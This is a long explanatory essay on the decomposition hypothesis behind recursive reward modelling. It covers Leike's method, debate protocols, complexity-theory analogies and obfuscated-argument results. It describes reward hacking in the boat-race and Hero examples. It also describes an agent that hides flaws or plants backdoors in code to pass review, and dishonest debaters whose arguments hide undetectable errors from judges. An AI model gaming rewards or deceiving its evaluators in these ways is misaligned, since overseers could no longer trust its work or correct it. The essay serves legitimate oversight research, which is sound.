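# Can valuable tasks be broken into parts that people can check? The decomposition hypothesis behind recursive reward modelling

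## What does the hypothesis claim, and where does it come from?

Recursive reward modelling is a proposed method for training AI systems on work whose results people cannot judge well unaided. People judge the results with help from other, weaker AI systems, each of which reports on one aspect. Jan Leike, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, and five co-authors described the method in 2018. It is one of several proposals, known as scalable oversight, that are meant to let people train AI systems using human judgement even when the systems' work is hard for people to check.

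The method depends on the hypothesis that, for much valuable work, the question "is this result good?" splits into narrower questions that people can answer with some help, and that the answers lead to the right verdict on the whole. People could then use the method to train systems on work that no single person could assess, but they would have no trustworthy signal for work that does not split in this way. Leike and his co-authors never state the hypothesis as one proposition, and its most ambitious version goes beyond anything they wrote.

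### Reward modelling

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a system that takes a series of actions, by giving it a numerical reward and adjusting its behaviour so that it collects more. In a video game, the reward is the score. Most real tasks have no score, and a substitute can go badly wrong. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike recalled an agent that OpenAI had trained to race a boat in a game that gave points for passing over buoys along the track. The agent found a lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing, and circled there without finishing the race.

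He compared it with a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The move turned a match against the champion Lee Sedol. Both systems did something a person would not do, but only AlphaGo's move served the goal. A system that merely copied people would avoid the lagoon, but it would also never find a move like AlphaGo's.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes that a machine learn its goal from people and work out for itself how to achieve it. The user gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, for instance by choosing the better of two attempts. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback, and its predictions become the agent's reward. The agent and the reward model train at the same time, and the user keeps giving feedback to correct the reward model's errors, because an agent will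 exploit errors in a reward model that has stopped learning. Leike said in an interview that an agent playing the Atari game Hero collected reward by starting to shoot at a spider from close range and then turning away, because the reward model scored the shot as a hit.

Leike and colleagues base this on two assumptions. One is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data. The other, which matters more for decomposition, is that for many tasks people want done, it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce the behaviour that leads to it. Leike often uses the example of a backflip, which most people can recognise on video but few can perform. "Easier" can mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. They note that a bare yes-or-no answer is an exception, because it is no easier to check than to produce. Asking for an explanation as well restores the advantage,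 since an explanation is usually easier to check than to find.

### The recursive procedure

Ordinary reward modelling fails when the user cannot tell a good result from a bad one. The result may be too technical (machine code), too complex (a corporate network, a folded protein) or too slow to show its effects (a new gene released into an ecosystem). For such cases, Leike and colleagues propose training the assistants first.

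1. The user trains a first agent, A₁, by reward modelling from direct feedback, on a task whose results the user can judge alone.
2. The user trains a second agent, A₂, on a harder task, and A₁ helps to evaluate what A₂ produces. It may summarise large amounts of material, supply background information, or solve a sub-problem that the user has carved off.
3. The pattern repeats. At step k, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate agent Aₖ.

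The helper's task always differs from the task of the agent being evaluated. For example, A₂ might design something, while A₁ learns only to report on designs. For the series to progress to harder tasks, the helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the agent's at every step. As the series progresses, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the detail to systems that are already somewhat trusted.

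In the interview, Leike worked through the example of designing a computer chip. The agent produces a schematic too complicated for even an expert to understand. But the expert knows which criteria matter, such as how many operations the chip performs per second and how much heat it gives off. A separate helper works on each criterion and might produce a document on thermal properties or a predicted benchmark result. If the thermal report is itself too hard to judge, the user asks how to check such a report and splits the task again, until a person can answer every remaining question directly. Training starts at the bottom of this tree and moves up. Eventually, a single model learns to predict what the whole tree of people and helpers would conclude, and that model provides the reward for the agent designing the chip.

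In 2019, Leike said the recursive part was "only in the idea stage". A good test needed a task that was too hard to evaluate directly but easy enough for the systems of the day, and few tasks met both conditions. He suggested a toy version in which an amateur judges whether a chess position is checkmate while a helper colours the squares under threat. He thought it would be a weak demonstration because chess programs already existed, but it would show how well training works when the human judge occasionally makes mistakes.

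### Two examples, and what the helpers report

The 2018 paper gives two hypothetical worked examples. In one, the user wants an agent that writes a fantasy novel, but reading every draft in full is slow and expensive. In the other, the agent runs a series of experiments and writes a research paper.

| Result to evaluate | Evaluation subtasks |
|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | Summarise the plotline; check spelling and grammar; summarise character development; assess the flow of the prose |
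| Research paper | Check that the experiments were correct; that the paper is clear and well written; that it is interesting; that it is novel; that it reflects the results accurately |

Leike and colleagues say that each subtask in the novel example is strictly simpler than writing a novel, because it concerns a single aspect and requires far less text. They add that most educated people could assist in this way. For the research paper, they point to peer review. Writing an outstanding paper takes expertise, brilliance and hard work, but a large network of reviewers routinely assesses such papers.

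The table includes two kinds of help with the parts of a task. Some entries are verdicts to be combined, such as a report that the experiments were correct. Others are aids to one overall judgement, such as a plot summary, which leaves the user to decide whether the plot is any good. The research paper example relies more on verdicts, and the novel example more on aids. Verdicts can lead to a wrong evaluation if they are combined incorrectly, and a summary can do so if it leaves out something important.

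The novel's list also ends with "and so on". *Scalable agent alignment*, a talk by Leike (2019), has a slide with a similar checklist for a paper, which asks whether it is well written, whether it is novel, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct, and then ends in an ellipsis. A later slide fills in three answers as "yes" and one as "N/A", and adds a thumbs-up that presumably stands for the verdict on the whole paper. Much of the hypothesis concerns the criteria left unlisted and how the answers combine into an overall verdict.

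### Dividing the evaluation and dividing the work

In recursive reward modelling, Leike and colleagues divide the evaluation of the work rather than the work itself. One agent may write a whole novel, by whatever process it learned in training, and only the job of judging the novel is split up. Similarly, when an agent proposes a plan, a helper can look for its largest weakness without contributing to the plan. The helper presents that one objection to the user, who decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, and marks the plan accordingly.

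The paper contrasts this with an alternative called imitating expert reasoning, in which the work itself is divided. In the paper's example, a system works out how many pineapples there are in Denmark by asking how many people live there, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage, and then combining the answers. A model trained to reason this way follows steps that an expert would recognise, which should make it easier to interpret and trust. Recursive reward modelling gives up that advantage but leaves the system free to choose how it produces the result. The authors think it may be the more economically competitive of the two approaches.

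The method doesn't require people to divide the work of writing a novel, so some familiar objections, such as that committees write bad novels, don't apply to it. But judging a novel also takes thinking, and the method does require that thinking to be divided into parts. This is why Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their divided evaluation resembles the divided reasoning in the pineapple example.

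Both approaches belong to iterated amplification, a family of training schemes associated with Paul Christiano. In these schemes, a person helped by copies of a model produces the training signal for the next model, which then helps the person train the one after it. Leike and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling, where other versions use imitation or supervised learning.

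Factored cognition is the broader idea that hard thinking can be done in many small, mostly independent pieces. The research organisation Ought explains it in *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment about what you could find out in 15 minutes at a computer if you could hand tasks to 100 very fast copies of yourself, each with its own 15 minutes. If each copy also had 100 assistants, there would be 10,000 assistants two levels down. The open question is which problems would still be out of reach.

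Ought's contributors see little context and do not know the big picture, but the helpers in recursive reward modelling can see more. An agent that summarises the plot of a novel has to read the novel, though its report covers only the plot. The evaluation hypothesis is therefore weaker than factored cognition in general. Someone may believe that a good reader can report usefully on one aspect of a book while doubting that a hundred people with one page each could do so. A drawback of the weaker hypothesis is that the user must trust a helper that has seen far more than the user has.

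### Fuzzy tasks and hard-to-supervise tasks

The same list of subtasks includes checking spelling, which anyone can do with a dictionary, and judging whether a research paper is interesting, which is harder to settle. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes "crisp" from "fuzzy" tasks, using terminology partly taken from Leike. Crisp tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof or code for an experiment, have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree about the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and competent judges may disagree.

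Fuzziness alone does little harm. It is hard to specify what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise one easily, and their answers make good training data. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) gave examples of fuzzy questions that trainers already pay people to answer, such as which of two responses is better or whether a statement is true. He expected people to eventually become unable to answer them as the work they were evaluating became harder.

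Some tasks are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgements of the results are systematically wrong and not just noisy. Adding more judges averages out random errors, but if the judges share a bias, it only makes the wrong answer look more certain. An agent trained on their judgements then learns to make exactly the errors they overlook. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in without supporting evidence. Experiments allowed physicists to correct the mistake, but an evaluator who has to decide now has no such experiment to rely on.

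Dividing the evaluation is supposed to turn a hard-to-supervise question into easier ones, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it always will. For example, judging whether a new AI system is safe requires deciding how much a given experiment on a different model reveals about it, and experts may disagree about that narrow question as much as about the broad one. Bowkis and colleagues still see division as useful when each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this is true of AI safety research.

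### The hypothesis as five claims

The term "decomposition hypothesis" covers at least five separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

1. **Judging is easier than producing.** A person can assess a result with less effort or skill than it took to make it.
2. **The judging splits.** The question of whether the result is good divides into narrower questions, each easier to answer correctly than the original.
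3. **The list can be made complete.** Between them, the narrower questions cover everything that matters about the result.
4. **The verdicts recombine.** Correct verdicts on the parts yield the correct verdict on the whole, and small errors in the parts stay small.
5. **The scope is wide.** All of this holds for most economically valuable work.

Only the claim that judging is easier than producing appears among the numbered assumptions of the 2018 paper. This claim is about effort, and a judge can spend far less effort than an author and still be wrong. For example, reviewing a treatise takes less time than writing it, but the reviewer may misjudge it because of prejudices common at the time.

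Even if evaluating a result is easier than producing it, the evaluation may not split into simpler parts. A wine may be easier to taste than to make, yet the taster may be unable to say which separate qualities led to the verdict. Leike and colleagues write as though a hierarchy of ever more capable agents would follow once evaluation is easier than production, but they also state that each helper's task must be simpler and narrower than the task above it. Easier evaluation doesn't guarantee this, though the examples of the novel and the research paper make it plausible for two kinds of result.

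Leike and colleagues say the division must be exhaustive, because the agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They call it an important open question whether errors build up from one level to the next, and Leike said a year later that his team had not yet done much work on it. Leike and colleagues do not claim to have solved either problem. They say that the whole programme is not guaranteed to succeed and that nobody should take it for a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

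Leike told the interviewer that he pictured a human expert, who knows what to care about in the task, setting the divisions essentially by hand. He guessed that three or five levels would be enough for many tasks. Agents would have to propose the divisions themselves only far in the future, when people no longer knew how to break down an evaluation at all, and people would then judge the proposals.

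### How much work did the authors claim to cover?

The claim readers most often overstate is the hypothesis's scope. Leike and colleagues assume that evaluation is easier for "many tasks", which could still be a minority. They also mention "essentially all economically valuable tasks that can be done on a computer", but in a separate argument that such tasks fit the format of reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees a screen, moves a mouse, presses keys and receives a reward. Putting book-keeping or novel-writing in that format shows where a reward would go but does not supply one, and the lack of a suitable reward is the problem the paper starts from.

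The paper's outlook is that "most" real-world problems can be cast as reinforcement learning. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike said he wanted agents that do "most things that humans can do with a mouse and a keyboard". He called this a clearly scoped reinforcement learning problem, but immediately added that the reward function was less clear.

In the interview he made two stronger statements about the recursive method itself. He claimed that it could, in principle, "capture a lot of human economic activity", and later called it a very general method, meant in the end for "any kind of task that humans typically do". The first is a claim about coverage, though "a lot" and "in principle" leave it well short of saying that the method would cover most work in practice. The second describes an ambition. The 2018 paper also suggests, by analogy with the theory of computation, that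 the method can cover a very general space of tasks, and that argument needs to be assessed separately.

The claim that the hypothesis holds for most valuable work is therefore stronger than what Leike and his co-authors wrote. It is still worth testing, because they also want the training of aligned agents to carry no penalty in cost or performance, so that nobody has a reason to build unaligned ones. A method that covers a fifth of valuable work might be very useful within that fifth. For the rest, developers would have the same commercial reasons to train agents but would have to use some other training signal, so the incentive to build unaligned agents would remain.

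### The tasks that may fall outside

The tree of helpers needs a bottom level where a person can look at something and give sound feedback. Leike called a task difficult to ground if it has no such level. When the interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked about such tasks among other possible weaknesses, Leike said the method was probably not well suited to them. He said moral philosophy might be one, because hard facts and empirical evidence on its questions are difficult to get and it relies on intuitions that may be difficult to teach.

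He then imagined training an agent to write "a really good book in moral philosophy". Part of the evaluation works as it did for the research paper. One can ask how novel the book is relative to the existing literature, whether it is interesting, and whether it makes intuitive sense. But he thought progress in moral philosophy would mean that readers changed their values in the right direction, and he said of this, "I don't really know what would be a good way to evaluate."

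The claim that the judging splits into easier judgements fails here. The list of criteria could well be complete, because anyone can add "are its moral conclusions right?", but that question is no easier to answer than the question about the whole book. One might divide it further, into the force of each argument and the plausibility of each premise, and for many books that would help. It would not work for a book whose argument requires readers to give up the intuitions they use to judge premises.

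Suppose the task is to write a novel that sets out a new ethical theory. This combines Leike's example of a work of philosophy with the 2018 paper's example of a fantasy novel, which had no theory to defend, and it is harder than either. The user would want reports on the plot, characters and prose, and on whether the theory is any good. These reports might not be independent. If the heroine abandons her family in the last chapter, a helper that reports on character development may mark the decision as unmotivated, even though the theory developed over the previous four hundred pages requires it.

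## Does the theory of computation support the hypothesis?

Leike and colleagues support their method with an analogy from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, which fits the claim that judging is easier than producing. The analogy comes from work on debate, a related scheme where two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges a small part of the dispute. Researchers have proved theorems about debate, and the conditions of those theorems show fairly exactly what must be true before judgements of the parts can replace a judgement of the whole.

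### Finding a round trip and checking one

The 2018 paper's example is the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Given a map of cities with roads between some of them, the task is to find a round trip that visits every city exactly once.

Suppose there are 20 cities. A proposed trip is a list of all 20 in order, and checking it takes 20 look-ups, one per leg, to see whether each road exists, plus a quick check that no city appears twice. Finding a trip by trying them all takes far longer. From a fixed starting city there are 19 choices for the next stop, then 18, and so on. This counts each trip twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, possible trips. A computer that tried a billion of them a second would need almost two years. A twenty-first city would add one look-up to the check and multiply the number of trips by 20. Cleverer methods exist, but in the worst case the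 known ones still take time that grows exponentially with the number of cities.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The round-trip problem is in NP, with the trip itself as the proof. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, and Leike and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that evaluation is easier than production for many tasks.

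The theory of computation gives the hypothesis little support, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. If NP is larger than P, checking a solution is easier than finding one for some of these problems, but it doesn't follow that a novel or a legal opinion can be checked quickly. Someone would first have to specify the check, and for most valuable work nobody has done so.

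The analogy does explain why bare yes-or-no answers are an exception, and why asking for an explanation helps. "Yes, there is a round trip" gives the listener nothing to check, but if the answer includes the route, the listener can check it with 20 look-ups. If the right answer is "no", there is no route to show, and computer scientists know of no short proof that works for every map. So asking for an explanation restores the advantage of checking only where a short explanation exists.

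Leike gave more exceptions in a later post, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Writing your signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is yours. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Asking for more information solves the encryption problem, since the sender can hand over the key. It helps less with the signature, because a forger can tell the same story as the owner.

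Leike also warned that work may be much harder to judge if its author intended it to deceive. A malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would approve the code. If the reviewer could not safely run the code, Leike thought it might be easier to rewrite it from scratch than to find the flaw. This matters because an agent rewarded for passing an evaluation can learn to hide flaws even if nobody intended it to.

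### What another layer of help adds

Leike and colleagues compare ordinary reward modelling to the formula ∃x φ(x), which means "there is an x for which φ(x) is true". The agent supplies x, and the user evaluates φ, a yes-or-no test. One layer of assistance changes the formula to ∃x∀y φ(x,y), which means "there is an x such that φ(x,y) is true for every y". The agent proposes x, a helper responds with y, and the user judges x in light of y.

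The extra layer helps when the user wants the shortest round trip through the cities. The 20 look-ups are no longer enough, because a shorter trip may exist among the other 6 × 10¹⁶, so a helper searches for one. The agent's trip is x, the helper's trip is y, and φ is the statement that x is at most as long as y. The user only has to add up the distances in each trip and compare the totals. If the helper is as good at searching as the agent and finds nothing shorter, the user has good reason to accept the agent's trip, which nobody could have assessed by looking at it alone.

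Each further layer adds another reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of two debaters advising someone on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Without Bob's last reply, the judge would have chosen Alaska.

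The quantifier "for every y" also means that a single y for which φ fails is enough to reject x. The user judges only the worst objection and never has to combine verdicts on several parts. This suits a bridge or a mathematical proof, where one failure is fatal, but it suits a novel less well, because readers forgive a weak subplot if the rest is good. The user could take the rest into account, since φ depends on x as well as y, but would then need to know the whole novel, which the helper's report was meant to make unnecessary.

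Leike and colleagues also suggest that recursive reward modelling can cover a very general space of tasks, because basically every formal statement that mathematicians care about can be written with a finite number of alternating quantifiers. But writing a question in this form does not make it answerable. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, takes one "for every" and one "there is", and this does not help anyone decide whether it is true. Its quantifiers range over all the numbers, while those in the complexity argument range over objects of limited size, such as trips through 20 cities. Most paid work also does not come as a formal statement.

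### How far debate reaches with perfect players

Irving and colleagues ask how hard a question the judge can settle as the debate gets longer. They replace the human judge with H, a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a statement is true, and put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

| Statements in the debate | Formula | Class of questions settled | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|---|
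| None | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| One | ∃x H(q,x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | ∃x∀y H(q,x,y) | Σ₂P, two steps above P | Two-round game |
| A fixed number, n | n alternating quantifiers | ΣₙP, n steps above P | n-round game |
| A number that grows with the question | Quantifiers that grow with the question | PSPACE | Game of variable length |

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in any competitive game of limited length and the simulation of a physical process over an exponential number of steps. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because logicians already knew that every such problem can be written in the form shown in the last row of the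 table.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven.

1. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. She gives four below 8, which is right, so she has to claim three from 8 to 15, where there are two. Bob points to the upper half.
2. She claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to the range from 12 to 15.
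3. She claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob points to 14–15.
4. She admits that 14 is not prime, and has to claim that 15 is. The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

The judge does a few additions and tests one number. Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ directly would mean testing about 10³⁰ numbers, but the debate would take only 100 rounds. The full justification for the right answer is the whole tree of possible arguments, but the judge sees only one path through it. That path is good evidence only because Bob always knows which half contains the lie.

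Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They rest their hopes on the claim, which they regard as empirical, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. In a small first experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that judged from those pixels alone. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

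The theorem also requires debates to get longer as the questions get bigger. Leike guesses that three or five levels of helpers would be enough for many tasks, but that corresponds to a fixed row of the table, well below PSPACE.

### What the judge brings to the analogy

The theorem defines the right answer as whatever follows from the judge, H. Whether 15 is prime does not depend on who checks it, so in that case H and the truth agree. When H stands for a person, optimal debate finds the answer that the person's judgements imply, including the consequences of any prejudice. Debate can make up for gaps in a judge's knowledge, but the theorem does not show that it corrects the judge's systematic errors.

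Leike and colleagues simplify further by treating the user's evaluation as a yes or no. People usually approve to some degree, so someone has to decide how much approval counts as a yes.

Later researchers have questioned whether the theorem applies to people. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should start from learning, rather than from the tempting inference that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems. This matters for reward modelling because optimal play is only useful if training produces it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for human error. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Anyone applying the result has to supply both rates, and it is unclear what would count as measuring them for judgements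 such as whether a chapter is well paced.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew where the error was. But in debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate (*Debate update*, 2020). They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

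In their recipe, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way, without ever needing to know which claims are false. After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true, or the argument contains a set of plausible false claims from which almost anything follows.

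If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. To have an even chance, the judge has to check 500 different steps. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is false and still be able to say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. A debater who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent steps should be only 37% sure that all are right. When Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out honest arguments, the tree had around 30 statements before it was half written out. For the honest side to win at the bottom of such a tree, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a single statement, and they thought this was probably unreasonable.

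Long arguments are much safer if they can survive some errors. If the 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, checking 22 random steps will expose a failed argument about nine times in ten. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough to search or robust enough to fail only when it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

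Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims it has no prime factors, and argues that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows this is wrong because quick tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. For example, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by any odd prime p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. But to say which half of the dishonest argument is false, the honest debater would have to find a factor of RSA-2048, and the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to factor such numbers.

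Leike replied that recursive reward modelling could supervise this case easily, because a helper can explain how primality tests work and a person can accept the test as sufficient evidence. This is a good reply to the example, and Barnes and Christiano had largely anticipated it. They called the example simplistic, didn't expect it to cause trouble in practice, and thought the physics arguments were much harder to tell from honest ones.

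Leike also argued that the problem bears less on his method than on factored cognition, because recursive reward modelling is only meant to work where evaluation is easier than generation. That is consistent with the 2018 paper, but it protects the method by narrowing its scope. The method would not cover any kind of work for which an agent can produce persuasive arguments with flaws that can't be found.

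### Knowing without being able to say why

In the harder version of the problem, an honest system is reliably right about something but has no argument that a person could follow. Barnes and Christiano point out that human experts are often in this position. They think an expert is justified in being 90% confident far more often than the expert could write down, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence whose every step a layperson could verify. The expert thinks in concepts that the layperson lacks, and may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than any argument.

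Leike discusses a hypothetical system that predicts biological processes in detail but explains them poorly. It could design a new drug by predicting the drug's effects on the body. People with equally capable helpers still couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without human trials, and the trials would miss side effects that took longer than the trials to appear.

He proposes a strict rule for code. If an agent writes a program that relies on its intuition that some number is prime, and it can offer no evidence, a helper points out the gap and the user throws the program away, whether the intuition is sound or the agent is trying to slip in a bug. The rule is safe, but the user may lose a lot by giving up programs that would have worked and having to run slower ones or ask people to do the job. Leike thought that even a large loss of this kind might be acceptable in alignment research,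 where the system does not compete with less careful rivals in a market. In ordinary commercial work it does compete with them, and the goal in the 2018 paper was for aligned agents to have no such disadvantage.

He doubted that the problem was common. His team had compared how well a model could tell good answers from flawed ones with how well its written critiques exposed the flaws. A large gap would mean that the model could detect flaws it was not reporting. The gap was surprisingly small, but it did not shrink as models grew, which worried him. Those models were far less capable than today's, so the measurement is weak evidence about systems whose knowledge exceeds that of the people judging them.

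If much expert knowledge cannot easily be written down, the claim that evaluation can be split into parts fails for tasks that depend on that knowledge. Adding helpers would not fix this, because they could report only that the agent is usually right. A user might reasonably rely on that track record, but would then be trusting the agent's past results on other tasks instead of evaluating the result at hand.

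### Debate between players with limited power

The results about PSPACE rely on debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano observe that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can only trust answers to problems in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers. This removes most of the gain shown in the table above. Debate could still save a lot of human time on questions whose answers have a complete written justification, and later theorems are mostly about this saving.

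*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a result of this kind. In its simplest protocol, one debater writes out the entire argument, the other names a step it claims is wrong, and a person checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, and an honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task does. If an AI system drafted a legal contract, a rater would see the same number of sentences whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand. Obfuscation isn't a threat, because the honest debater can examine every written step.

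The paper extends the protocol to judgements on which people disagree. Suppose a debater is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. The debater has to state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If the opponent objects, a group of raters looks at that study, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

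This works under three conditions.

- **A complete argument exists.** People could in principle have checked all of it, given enough time.
- **The debaters can predict human judgement accurately** on every step.
- **The conclusion is not too sensitive.** If the raters' probabilities shift slightly, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K times as much. The number of judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of the argument's length.

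A constant number of human judgements can also be large. Taken literally, the published protocol samples human judgement several million times on the disputed step, even when K is 1. This figure comes from constants that make the proof work, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different constants in a version of the theorem that they checked by computer.

Writing everything out is a heavy requirement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that a programming agent would have to document how and why every piece of its code works. Their protocol lets the debate focus on one part without the rest being written out.

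1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. He does not have to find an error.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimates turn out to be, provided she named the right direction.

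Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a one in ten chance of being false. Alice can't profit from the flaw because she can't find it either. She can only guess which subclaim to continue with, and will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by just a tenth. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error there will be about a hundredth.

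Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can match a dishonest Alice on average, using not much more computing power than she has. An honest Alice can win if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. Stability limits how far small doubts can add up: if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ measures the argument's sensitivity. Without such a limit, a dishonest Bob could defeat a correct 1,000-step argument by claiming that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because each doubt would be too small for Alice to expose.

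A true claim with no stable argument therefore loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such a claim from a false one. Their method also needs each claim to split into only a few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ for q subclaims. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. In an earlier preprint, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the researchers found the error and corrected it for the July 2026 version.

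*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol and strengthens the guarantee. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob either shows that the division is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to examine. Suppose both sides agree that a claim holds if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If she is lying, at most half do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one of the papers she cites at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. Eleven independent picks raise that to about 96%. If Alice claims instead that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one false report could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50.

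The number ρ measures this difference. It is 4 for the two-thirds majority and 50 for the bare majority. A debate with d levels needs on the order of ρᵈ runs, while a full search of the tree needs qᵈ. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels and ρ = 4, the debate needs on the order of 64 runs and the full search needs 970,299. But dividing an argument more finely does not make it more robust. If someone splits a 1,000-step proof in half ten times, ρ is 2 at each level, so the debate needs on the order of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, about as many as the proof has steps.

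In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does, whereas the earlier theorem held only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can use a person's verdicts but no information about how verdicts on different questions relate. All earlier theoretical work on debate treated human judgement this way.

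*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols without a second debater, in which a single system proves its claims to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, single-prover results of this kind require either that the conclusion survive errors in a small fraction of the judgements, or that the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Human judgement seems unlikely to follow such a pattern, so in practice these protocols also depend on robust arguments.

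### The rule for combining the parts

All the recursive protocols start from a rule for combining answers, which Li and colleagues call an aggregator. It takes a question, a list of subquestions and their answers, and by definition returns the right answer to the question whenever those answers are right. Li and colleagues assume the rule is simple and that everyone agrees on it before the debate begins. For a claim that needs all its supporting claims, the rule is "and". For the published papers, it is a majority vote.

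The theorems therefore assume three of the five claims that make up the decomposition hypothesis: that the judging can be split into parts, that the list is complete and that the verdicts can be recombined. Given these assumptions, they prove that a person can check the result with little effort. They give no evidence that the assumptions hold for novels or business plans. Even for the published papers, somebody has to decide that a majority is the right test, and studies that share a mistake can all be wrong.

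The debate can include the rule itself. The argument is then a tree in which each statement has supporting statements below it, plus a statement that if all of these are true, the one above is true. The judge can examine this extra statement like any other. For debate, the factored cognition hypothesis is then that every question has a tree for the right answer in which a person can verify every statement at the bottom. For a novel, one of those statements would be that a consistent plot, convincing characters and good prose together make a good book, and a person would probably want to read the book before confirming it.

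This version of the hypothesis requires only that a suitable tree exists, and in debate a powerful system finds it. If people have to find the divisions, as Leike expected them to do at first, the hypothesis has to be stronger. People tend to find good ways to divide a problem after they have worked on it for some time and learned the right concepts. Someone who sees only a small piece of the problem for a few minutes has little chance of doing that.

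### When a machine checks every step

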